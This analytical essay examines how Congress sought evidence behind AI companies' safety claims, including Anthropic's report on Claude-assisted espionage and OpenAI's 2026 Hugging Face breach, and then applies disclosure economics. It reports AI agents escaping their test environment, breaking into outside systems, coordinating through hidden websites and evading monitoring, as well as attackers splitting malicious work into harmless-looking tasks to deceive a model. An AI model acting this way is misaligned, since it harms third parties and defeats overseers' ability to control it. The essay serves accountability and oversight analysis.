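Researchers could test a weaker version of that claim by giving Claude Code similar tasks on a practice network. If it completed them with little help, Anthropic's account would be more plausible, though this wouldn't show what happened in September. An independent investigator with access to the logs could recount the share.

Anthropic also drew conclusions that its logs could not support. It wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns" across the leading AI models, though it had seen only its own. Graham told the subcommittees more firmly that the threat "affects all AI models". He also wrote that the campaign showed AI could make sophisticated groups more capable, and gave a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team. The estimate is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic had no comparison with what the same hackers could have done without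 Claude.

### What the subcommittees asked for

The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) had asked Amodei to testify, but Anthropic sent Graham, who spoke under oath. As head of the team that studies what the company's models can do, he was arguably better placed to answer technical questions, but he got few of them.

Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack. Graham said the attackers had hidden their location, divided the work into innocent-looking tasks and deceived the model about their purpose. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked whether a person or software had found the attack. Graham said automated detection had triggered a human investigation.

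The committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what visibility they have into such incidents, and Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics. Graham had testified that Anthropic coordinated with "authorities", but nobody asked which ones, or whether any had confirmed the findings.

Google might also have been able to check Anthropic's account. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, testified alongside Graham, and Google was an obvious candidate to have received Anthropic's indicators. No member asked him whether it had, or whether it had found the same group in its own systems. Hansen did say that Google had seen hackers use AI-enabled malware in active operations, although in writing he had said only that they were "experimenting" with it. His statement offers some support for the general trend,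 but not for Anthropic's account of this campaign.

No member asked for the logs, the indicators or the method behind the 80 to 90 percent figure. The only written question to Graham afterwards came from James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, who asked about keeping AI safe in an age of quantum computing. Graham answered by repeating the recommendations in his testimony. The new details in the printed record come from what Graham volunteered and from the few questions about how Anthropic detected the attack.

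Several members were more interested in what the attack meant for policy, and some described it imprecisely. Magaziner called it an attack on American organisations. Graham's written testimony described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies", which may include American firms without specifying them. Josh Brecheen, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, said complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction". Graham had written that a human still had to approve the main steps.

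Magaziner and Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, also attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Graham had given them an argument by writing that the hackers used an American model because it was the best available, and that this was a direct result of limits on China's access to chips. Export controls may well have held back Chinese models, but no one could establish that from the logs of one campaign. The hackers might have preferred Claude for other reasons, and Graham offered no evidence about why they chose it.

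### Second-hand findings and closed briefings in 2026

Companies' findings also reached the House in 2026 through outside witnesses. On April 16 Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, testified to the select committee that had heard Clark. In his written testimony, Mahmood (2026) cited a letter OpenAI had sent the committee in February and an Anthropic post on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. An outside witness can't be expected to explain how a company reached its findings.

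Graham and a colleague from Anthropic's national security policy team led a closed House briefing on Mythos, a newer model from the company, CyberScoop reported, citing The Hill. Members asked whether the federal government was using the model and where CISA stood. Anthropic and OpenAI had recently given the Homeland Security Committee another closed briefing. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who had chaired the December hearing with Brecheen, missed the Mythos briefing but said he planned to hold a hearing related to the model.

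## Congress's requests for OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face breach, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, running code and using other software. After the breach, members of Congress repeatedly asked OpenAI for its records, and Altman did not testify. Members had seldom asked for the records behind the findings that executives brought to Congress in the earlier cases.

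Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had got into its systems. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its own agents were responsible, and added a week later that the agents had also compromised accounts on other services. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened.

Hugging Face had its own evidence of the breach and published a technical account on July 29. This put Congress in a better position than it had been in with Anthropic's espionage report, which named no victims. But only OpenAI knew what it had told the agents to do, what its staff had noticed at the time and whether anything similar had happened before.

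### Private meetings and a request for a briefing

The first contacts were private. Altman was due to visit Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, in the last week of July. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Warner's spokesperson would not say what was on the agenda. Two months later, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties, but what OpenAI told them is not public.

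On July 31 Andy Ogles, who chairs the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, its senior Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing. In their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), they questioned how rigorously OpenAI secured and monitored its test environments and expressed concern that it had failed to detect the activity in real time. They set no date, but the announcement, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026), said they wanted it "as soon as possible".

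A briefing was a sensible first request because it is quick and OpenAI could use it to explain details that would be dangerous to publish. But Ogles and Ramirez asked for no documents, so they might have had only their notes from the briefing to compare with OpenAI's later statements.

On August 4 a group of State Attorneys General (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant records of the breach. Ogles and Ramirez did not ask the company to preserve anything, and neither did the House Democrats who wrote to it the following week. The dispute over Meta's virtual reality research shows why preservation matters, since the evidence that would settle that dispute may no longer exist.

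### The letters of August 10

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led the largest request. On August 10, he and 28 other House Democrats sent Altman a letter asking him to release the incident logs publicly and to answer 23 questions, many with several parts, by August 24 (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Twenty-two of the same members wrote to Amodei that day about incidents at Anthropic, and 19 members wrote to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Casar's group was in the minority party and needed Republican votes to issue a subpoena.

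OpenAI could have answered many of their factual questions in a sentence or two. They asked when the agents first reached the internet, when OpenAI stopped them, how many times in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. They also asked how and when OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

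These questions were far more specific than those senators had asked Altman and Amodei in 2023. Members used some of them to check the company's public statements. Altman had said in a podcast interview that OpenAI "paused training" after detecting the incident, so they asked whether he meant all its models or only the prototype involved. Finally, they asked what OpenAI still did not know. A company can answer that question without revealing anything hazardous, and its own publications tend to omit the answer.

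The request for the logs was harder to grant. The members did not define "logs", which could cover the agents' actions, the messages they exchanged and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. These records might include stolen passwords or Hugging Face's private data. They might also describe unrepaired software flaws, which the members had evidently considered, since they asked whether other users of the software were still exposed. A competitor could also use the agents' written reasoning to train its own models.

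Those are good reasons not to publish the logs in full, but weaker reasons not to show them to a committee in confidence or publish them with the dangerous parts removed. The members asked for neither alternative. They were more flexible about the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI could either hand over or "characterize in detail".

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic had disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests, beginning in April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models, hosted the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. The letter to Amodei, also from Rep. Casar's office, included 17 questions and the same request for logs.

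One question was whether Anthropic had found the incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. If so, Anthropic had failed to notice three break-ins for up to three months, though it had told Congress in 2025 how it caught Chinese hackers who were using Claude.

The members also questioned Anthropic's explanation of its incidents. The company had classified them as operational failures rather than alignment failures, in which models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Its reason was that the models had believed the internet they were using was a simulation. The members pointed out that the published evidence for this belief seemed to be the models' own written reasoning. Anthropic's researchers had previously found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether the company had tested the claim in any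 other way, such as by rerunning the evaluations under changed conditions.

This was probably the best question in any of the letters. The members used Anthropic's published research to find the weakest step in its argument and suggested experiments that could strengthen it. Anthropic could have answered safely because the question was about its method, not how to attack anyone. The answer also matters for policy. If the models really thought they were in a simulation, the remedy is mainly to run tests more carefully, but if they knew they were attacking real companies, the fault lies in the models.

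It is unclear how Anthropic answered. Some related incidents became public without the companies having to disclose them. On August 4, the British government's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unsanctioned actions involving real people or accounts during the institute's tests.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied to the House Democrats on August 31, a week late. On August 26, it had released a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety research groups, had released a 91-page analysis (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI referred the members to both documents, a blog post, a presentation its staff had given at the Black Hat security conference, and technical reports by Hugging Face and the software company JFrog.

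OpenAI's report was more candid than Facebook's response to senators in August 2021. The company disclosed that it was unaware of the breach for about a week and that its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. It also conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

On September 2 Casar told Altman that the reply was "insufficient", mainly because OpenAI had not released the logs. Casar (2026) listed nine matters he considered unanswered and set a new deadline of September 15. His strongest objection is about the number of incidents. OpenAI's reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but according to Casar it neither described nor counted them. A count of past incidents would not help an attacker, and without one Congress can't tell whether the July breach was an isolated event or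 the worst of many.

He also wrote that OpenAI had not given the models' safety classification or named any government agency it had told about the incident. A company could also normally state these facts without risk, unless an investigating agency had asked it to keep quiet.

It is also reasonable to request the task prompt, the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. Casar noted that both August reports described the prompt but neither reproduced it. Its wording could show whether the agents disobeyed a clear limit or exploited a vague one. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems with standard prompts that companies can customise. Publishing a standard prompt would have revealed little, while any changes OpenAI made to it could help explain what went wrong. The company did not respond when Forlini asked about this.

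Casar's complaint that OpenAI had not committed to safeguards that would "guarantee no recurrence" was weaker, because no developer could honestly promise that. Congress would also have learned very little from such a commitment, since a company can make one without disclosing any records.

### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI's best answer to the charge of secrecy was that it had let outsiders examine its records. METR, which grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 before its release, had publicly urged independent investigations of incidents like this one. OpenAI then announced that METR would make a "third-party assessment of the model behavior observed during the incident", a scope that excluded the behaviour of OpenAI's managers and staff.

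Forlini reported that OpenAI also asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to July 13. METR (2026) described the investigation as focused "mostly" on that week, and Casar gave the starting date as June 26, so the investigators may have seen some earlier material. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to study more data and run more experiments.

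The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke to OpenAI's staff. METR thanked the company and called this access, which was much greater than any member of Congress is known to have received, "an excellent precedent". But to read every transcript in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 70 a day, so they relied on AI to help analyse them. According to Casar, they acknowledged they could not rule out errors in that analysis.

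METR listed several subjects that were outside its remit:

- earlier incidents during the training of OpenAI's models
- the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure
- the way OpenAI investigated the breach
- the changes OpenAI planned to make afterwards

These exclusions covered much of what Congress wanted to know. METR and Redwood could report independently on how the agents behaved during the worst week, but not on why OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warnings or whether its remedies were adequate. METR said it was an open question whether the incident was part of a broader pattern.

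Casar called the investigators "hand-picked", which suggests that they could be expected to go easy on OpenAI. OpenAI did pick them, but there is little sign that they were biased in its favor. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work and published the limits of its access. The investigators also concluded that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked. This corrected the usual explanation of the breach, that the agents had been looking for the answers. Outsiders could not have established this from OpenAI's public statements, so even restricted access was valuable.

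### The September letters

In early September, outside researchers found evidence that OpenAI's published account was incomplete. They discovered that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks through nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* reported that researchers then counted at least ten more undisclosed sites.

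In a September 9 letter to Altman, published by the Office of Sen. Blumenthal (2026), Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked when OpenAI had learned about the German site, because the researchers suspected that the company had known by June. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* noted that OpenAI had reported that incident under the European Union's AI Act. The United States had no equivalent federal law, so senators had to request the information from the company.

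Blumenthal was also the first of these members to question Altman directly about the terms of the outside investigation. He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated those terms, and asked whether the company had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested. He also asked whether the two groups had seen the prompts and the records of how OpenAI ran the agents for the whole period, and if not, why not. METR and Redwood could easily check the answers, because they know what they asked for.

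His other concern was that the records might become less useful. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models. METR and Redwood had relied heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote down. If later models reason in a form that people can't read, or leave important reasoning out of what they write, an investigator could receive every log and still not learn why an agent acted as it did.

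Hawley opened a formal investigation the same week. His letter was dated September 9, according to the Deccan Chronicle, and gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions and provide documents. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that Hawley wanted internal communications and the reasoning behind decisions by OpenAI's leaders. Casar had instead requested logs, which could show what the agents did. Finding out who knew about the earlier warnings and why testing continued would require emails, meeting notes and similar documents.

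According to The Next Web, a team at OpenAI saw in late May that an agent was using the internet without permission but did not understand the implications, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed in July. Hawley called the decision to continue "reckless". Whether it was depends on what the people who made the decision knew at the time, which is a good reason to ask for their communications.

On September 10, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Government specialists could study dangerous material without publishing it, and they would understand it better than most senators. Congress would then depend on the agencies' summary rather than OpenAI's.

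The table lists the main requests. A dash means that it is unclear what the company supplied.

| Request | What members asked for | Deadline | What the company supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ogles and Ramirez to OpenAI, July 31 | A briefing | As soon as possible | — |
| Casar and 28 others to OpenAI, August 10 | Public release of the logs and answers to 23 questions | August 24 | A reply on August 31 that cited published reports, but no logs |
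| Casar and 21 others to Anthropic, August 10 | Public release of the logs and answers to 17 questions | August 24 | — |
| Casar to OpenAI, September 2 | Full answers to the August questions and release of future findings | September 15 | — |
| Blumenthal to OpenAI, September 9 | Answers to seven questions, including lists of incidents and websites | September 24 | — |
| Hawley to OpenAI, September 9 | Answers to 16 questions, internal communications and policies | October 1 | A public statement citing its August report; any formal reply is unclear |
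| Van Hollen to OpenAI, September 10 | Access for federal cybersecurity agencies | Immediately | The same public statement; any access is unclear |

On the day Blumenthal wrote, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety standards, including a duty to give written notice when a model circumvents security controls. Even without such standards, OpenAI could have given Congress the count of past incidents that Casar had requested a month earlier, though a company can reasonably want its competitors to be under the same obligation before it discloses more.

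Meanwhile, senators were arranging to hear from outsiders. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, scheduled a one-hour private briefing for September 16, where a researcher who had investigated the breach was due to speak. The public can't check what companies or outsiders say in closed briefings, but hearing from outsiders gives senators a second account to compare with the company's.

### The charge of redaction

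Hawley accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" from its August report, according to Axios' *Scoop*. OpenAI's spokesperson said in response to the senators' letters that the company had conducted "an extensive investigation" and published "a detailed report". That does not answer Hawley's accusation, because a detailed report can still have important passages redacted.

METR and Redwood wrote in their report that, apart from what they had explicitly noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" (reposted by beSpacific, 2026). This is useful evidence that OpenAI did not distort their findings, but it also shows that OpenAI could remove material from their report before publication. The statement does not cover what OpenAI cut from its own report.

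The assurance also covers only METR and Redwood's conclusions, which were mostly about a single week. OpenAI had asked them to study July, so it didn't need to redact anything about May from their report. Hawley made a similar point, complaining that the investigators had "limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". That criticism is easier to support than the charge of redaction because METR itself stated the limits.

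OpenAI's report has gaps that are hard to attribute to security. Forlini found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which included specific lines of code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI included no code and none of the real messages between agents that its staff had shown at Black Hat three weeks earlier, though it had already judged those messages safe enough for a public audience of hackers and security specialists. OpenAI may have left them out simply for length or style, but members of Congress were more likely to read the report than to watch the presentation.

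### The hearing of September 30

Hawley's subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee held its hearing on AI agent attacks, *Rogue AI* (2026), the day before OpenAI's answers to him were due. He said he had invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that it had received the invitation five days before the hearing.

Nobody from OpenAI testified. Five days was short notice for a chief executive, but the company had finished its own report a month earlier and could have sent someone who worked on it, as Anthropic sent Graham in place of Amodei in 2025. It is unclear whether OpenAI offered another witness or whether Hawley would have accepted one.

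The senators instead heard about OpenAI's records from Chris Painter, METR's president. Painter (2026) wrote in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems". Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Painter said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, roughly 1,200 had communicated with one another, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

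Painter was a better witness on these facts than most outsiders, because his organisation, METR, had examined the transcripts. But his evidence about OpenAI's decisions was second-hand. He could not be expected to explain why the company resumed its evaluations in July or who approved that, since METR had not investigated it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, made transparency the first of his two recommendations. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told senators that there had been several groups of rogue agents, that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of the incidents. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaur escapes.

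The comparison is harsh on OpenAI, which had disclosed some of the other incidents itself, but the underlying complaint is fair. An investigator who sees only one incident can't tell how often such incidents happen or whether the company learned from them. Kokotajlo also said that the agents had apparently received reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests before the breach. If so, the kind of reassuring evaluation that executives have cited to Congress since 2023 gave no warning of the breach. OpenAI could help settle this by releasing the tests and scores.

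Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, spoke mainly about liability. He argued that existing law on negligence, defective products and deceptive business practices could apply to AI companies, though a clearer statute would be better. He also recommended strict liability, which would make developers pay for certain serious harms without proof that they had been careless. His proposals bear on transparency because people who sue a company can usually ask a court to make it produce documents. But strict liability might reduce the need for some of those documents, since plaintiffs would no longer have to show what the company's managers knew.

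Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents may never become public. Ashley Moody, a Florida Republican, asked the witnesses about transparency and ways to require companies to report incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, another group that tests AI models, wanted developers to preserve their agents' written reasoning. When he was asked how far AI was from reasoning in a form that humans could no longer clearly interpret, he answered, "Minus 12 months", explaining that researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had found passages they could not fully understand.

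### Requests outside Congress

It is unclear whether OpenAI met Hawley's October 1 deadline. His letter was a request, not a subpoena, but state officials had gone further by then. The Next Web reported that 42 attorneys general had opened a broader investigation of OpenAI. California's attorney general had also issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

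A private lawsuit, if it goes forward, may also require OpenAI to give the plaintiffs documents that it has not given Congress, though a judge could keep the most sensitive ones sealed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29, alleging that the breach violated the state's computer-access law. The group is seeking an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other companies' systems without permission, rather than money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

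## How much weight an unpublished finding deserves

The five cases differ in how much evidence Congress asked for and how much it received. The table compares them using the levels of disclosure described at the start. It also labels claims as alarming, reassuring or descriptive. Descriptive claims are accounts of what happened, such as OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach.

| Case | Level of disclosure | Kind of claim | What members asked for | What they got | Outside confirmation |
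|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook on teenagers and Instagram, 2021 | Nothing at first, then a published summary after a leak | Reassuring | The findings, then the underlying data without names | A letter that left out the studies, then two annotated slide decks | Leaked documents partly contradicted it |
| OpenAI on GPT-4, 2023 | Published summary | Reassuring | A list of tests and pass marks | The system card and a description of the review process | Partial; outsiders can't check the refusal rates |
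| Anthropic on biological weapons, 2023 | Testimony only, with an offer of private briefings | Alarming | No data, at least in public | A short blog post the next day | Partial; later studies support the claim about information but not the one about attacks |
| Anthropic on DeepSeek and Chinese hacking, 2025 | Testimony only for the DeepSeek scores, published summary for the hacking | Alarming | How Anthropic found the attack, but no data | Brief spoken answers | None known for the DeepSeek scores or for Claude's share of the hacking |
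| OpenAI on the Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Published summary, with fuller access for two outside groups | Descriptive | Logs, counts of incidents, internal messages | References to published reports, but no logs | Good for one week in July, poor for the months before it |

Members asked for the most evidence in 2021 and 2026, when a leak or a breach had already shown them that there was something to find, and the least when a company warned of a danger. This is risky because Congress can also write a bad law if the company has overstated the danger.

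### The likelihood ratio

A member who can't examine a finding can still estimate how likely the company would be to report it if it were false. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false, and it measures how far the report should move belief. Even a worrying report is worthless as evidence if the ratio is 1, because the company would be equally likely to make it either way.

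In this example, which uses invented numbers, a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that current AI models materially help attackers. The senator also thinks an AI company would be 80 percent likely to report alarming results if the models do help and 30 percent likely if they don't. In 100 such situations, the models would help attackers in 20, and the company would report alarming results in 16 of those. It would also report alarming results in 24 of the other 80. The models would help attackers in 16 of the 40 situations with an alarming report, so after hearing one, the senator should think there is a 40 percent chance that they do.

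The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.3, or about 2.7. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.67, which is again a 40 percent chance. An outside check with a ratio of 8 would instead raise the odds to 2, or a 67 percent chance.

Most of the difference comes from the chance of a false alarm. If that chance were 0.6 rather than 0.3, the company's report would raise the senator's belief only to 25 percent. If it were 0.1, the report would be as good as the outside check. Nobody has measured that chance for AI companies, though studies of sponsored research in other industries offer some guidance.

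A false alarm can come from an honest mistake as well as from self-interest. Anthropic's 2023 biology study had no group that used only the internet, so even an honest company could have run it and reported a danger that a search engine posed equally. Publishing the method lowers the chance of both kinds of error, because outsiders can find the mistakes and a company that expects them to look has more reason to be careful.

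A senator with both the company's report and the outside check could multiply the two ratios and reach 84 percent, but only if the two sources could not share an error. A second briefing about the same study adds almost nothing. For the same reason, the government officials who found Anthropic's biology results disquieting counted as a separate source only if they had examined the data themselves.

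Reassuring reports usually deserve less weight. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is safe. Suppose also that the company would have a 95 percent chance of announcing good test results if the model were safe and a 70 percent chance if it were not, since most companies can find some favourable result to mention. The likelihood ratio is about 1.4, so the announcement raises the senator's estimate only to about 58 percent.

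If the same company announced no good results, the senator's belief that the model is safe should fall to about 14 percent, because a safe model would lead to this silence only 5 percent of the time and an unsafe one 30 percent of the time. Silence from a company that nearly always offers reassurance is therefore much stronger evidence than the reassurance would be.

### Why silence can be bad news

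The economics paper *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) analyses what a buyer should conclude when a salesman withholds facts about a product. The salesman can report or conceal each fact he knows but can't lie about it, and the buyer, who is deciding how much to buy, can tell when he is concealing something. Milgrom suggested that the same analysis could apply to a regulated firm and its regulator.

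Suppose products have a quality score from 1 to 10, and buyers at first assume an undescribed product is average, about 5.5. Every salesman whose product scores 6 or higher will reveal its score to sell more. Buyers realise that any undescribed product must score between 1 and 5, so they lower their guess to 3, and salesmen with a 4 or a 5 reveal theirs too. This continues until only the worst product goes undescribed. Milgrom proved that in this situation the salesman always ends up disclosing everything that matters, because buyers assume that anything he withholds is very unfavourable.

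Some questions OpenAI left unanswered in 2026 nearly fit these conditions. Casar (2026) complained that no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. If the reports were false, OpenAI could have denied them in one sentence without helping an attacker. A member of Congress could therefore reasonably suspect that they were true, although OpenAI may not have finished investigating.

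Anthropic also replied to the House Democrats' August letter but released no logs. According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, Anthropic did not fully answer most of their questions. Like OpenAI, it did not say how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised limits. A company with a very low count would have had good reason to publish it, especially while its main competitor was in trouble. Neither company did, which is mild evidence that neither count was very low.

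Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so a sensible buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A congressional hearing is similar because time is short.

Davis's 2021 testimony shows how well Milgrom's rule can work. She gave percentages for four problems, and the lowest share of girls who said Instagram had made things better was 38 percent. She left out the share for body image. A senator who followed the rule would have guessed that it was no higher than 38 percent, and it was 22 percent.

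The rule also applies to vague numbers. In Milgrom's example, a salesman reports that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, and a buyer might infer that it does not exceed the standard by much. When Altman testified that GPT-4 refused disallowed requests more than 99 percent of the time, the safest assumption was that the true figure was only slightly above 99 percent.

### Why interested advice is vague

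Milgrom assumed that the salesman could not lie. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied what economists call cheap talk, where a better-informed adviser makes claims nobody can verify and has interests that partly differ from the listener's. They found that the adviser in effect divides the possible truths into ranges and reports only which range the truth falls in.

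Suppose an AI model's danger is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. Congress wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, while the company wants them 10 points looser. If Congress believed the company's exact numbers, the company would report 40 when the danger was 50. Congress would learn to add 10, the company would subtract more, and the numbers would become meaningless.

The company can still credibly report whether the danger is "low" or "high". If it says "low" for any danger below 70, Congress will set the strictness at 35, the middle of that range. If it says "high", Congress will choose 85. When the danger is exactly 70, the company wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from 35 and 85. It therefore prefers 35 when the danger is below 70 and 85 when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. However, "low" covers more than two-thirds of the possible danger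 levels.

The company can credibly give more detail when its interests are closer to those of Congress. In this example, if the company wanted rules 25 or more points looser than Congress did, nothing it said would be informative. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, and talk is useless when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss.

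A company that wanted stricter rules would have the opposite bias and would apply "high" to most of the range. Amodei might have used "substantial risk" in this way. The phrase could describe a very wide range of dangers, and the senators could not tell which of them his results supported.

### When disclosure is hazardous

Both results depend on assumptions that fail when the details of a finding could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system.

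Milgrom's conclusion requires that disclosure itself have no drawbacks. If publishing a result is dangerous, a responsible company will also withhold it, and the listener can't tell that company from one hiding something embarrassing. Silence is also harder to interpret when the listener doesn't know whether the company ran a test. Milgrom mentioned this possibility but did not analyse it.

Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and there is a 40 percent chance that a company has tested its model. The test is always right, and the company publishes the result only if the model is safe. A member of Congress who hears nothing should put the probability that the model is dangerous at 62.5 percent. If the member knew that the company had run the test, hearing nothing would prove that the model is dangerous. So finding out which tests a company has run can be as useful to Congress as seeing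 the results, and disclosing the names of tests is rarely hazardous.

Evidence for an alarming claim is often dangerous to publish because it consists of answers that would help an attacker. Evidence for a reassuring claim is more often a list of failures and refusals, which would help an attacker less, although the prompts may still need protection. A company that reassures Congress but won't release its results therefore deserves more suspicion than one that raises an alarm and withholds the details.

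Even an alarming study has parts that are safe to publish, such as its size and design, and Milgrom's reasoning still applies to those. A senator who noticed in July 2023 that Amodei had mentioned no comparison with the internet could have guessed that the comparison was either unfavourable or, as was the case, missing.

Milgrom also assumes that the listener can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Members of Congress can almost never do this. In 2021 the senators knew what Facebook had left out only because Haugen had given them the documents.

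Crawford and Sobel's model, in which an adviser is vague because the adviser and the listener want different things, fits some testimony better. But hazardous findings complicate this model too, because a company and a senator who both want to prevent an attack may agree that public testimony needs to be vague. The vagueness of Amodei's public statement is therefore weak evidence about his motives.

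A private briefing can help distinguish between the two explanations. If a company was vague in public only because the details were dangerous, it should be able to share them privately with members of Congress. If it is just as vague there, self-interest or weak evidence becomes a more likely explanation. The public can't use this test, but any senator who accepted Amodei's offer of a briefing could have.

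Sworn testimony falls between the model in which lying carries no penalty and the one in which lying is impossible, because a witness can lie but may be punished for it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two models as the ends of a continuum. A statement's position on it depends largely on how specific the statement is, since prosecutors can more easily prove that a witness invented a number than that a witness exaggerated in describing something. Members should therefore give more weight to the numbers in a witness's testimony than to its descriptions.

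Outside evidence is valuable in both models, but it can also lead sources to disclose less. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is costly, this effect can leave a listener worse off with more sources or better outside information. This may have happened to some extent in 2026, when OpenAI answered the House Democrats partly by referring them to METR and Redwood's analysis. That analysis could not replace OpenAI's own records of earlier incidents.

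Kartik and his coauthors also showed that when two people start with different beliefs, each should expect a more informative test to bring the other, on average, closer to their own starting view. A company that sincerely believes its warning should therefore expect a better test to persuade doubters. If it resists a test it could run safely and cheaply, members of Congress have reason to wonder how confident it is.

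### The case for relying on company testimony

Companies often see a danger before anyone else can, because they have models that nobody outside has used and can watch what millions of people do with the ones they have released. In May 2026 METR published an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reported that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR could do this work only because the companies gave it their most capable internal models and a great deal of non-public information.

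Congress would learn about some dangers very late if it ignored every finding until outsiders confirmed it. Anthropic described a trial that could properly test Amodei's warning nearly two years after he gave it. If the danger had grown as fast as he feared, legislators who waited for that trial would have had little time to act.

The oath also deserves some weight. The misleading parts of the sworn testimony from Amodei, Altman, Davis and Graham were mostly omissions and loose wording rather than made-up results. Most of what OpenAI told Congress about the Hugging Face breach, however, came in letters and published reports, not under oath. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reported that House Democrats wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but that only the Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen.

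Statements against a company's interest are more convincing still, even without published data, because a company would rarely make them if they were false. For example, Clark included a test in which DeepSeek's R1 outperformed the newest Claude models, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before it noticed.

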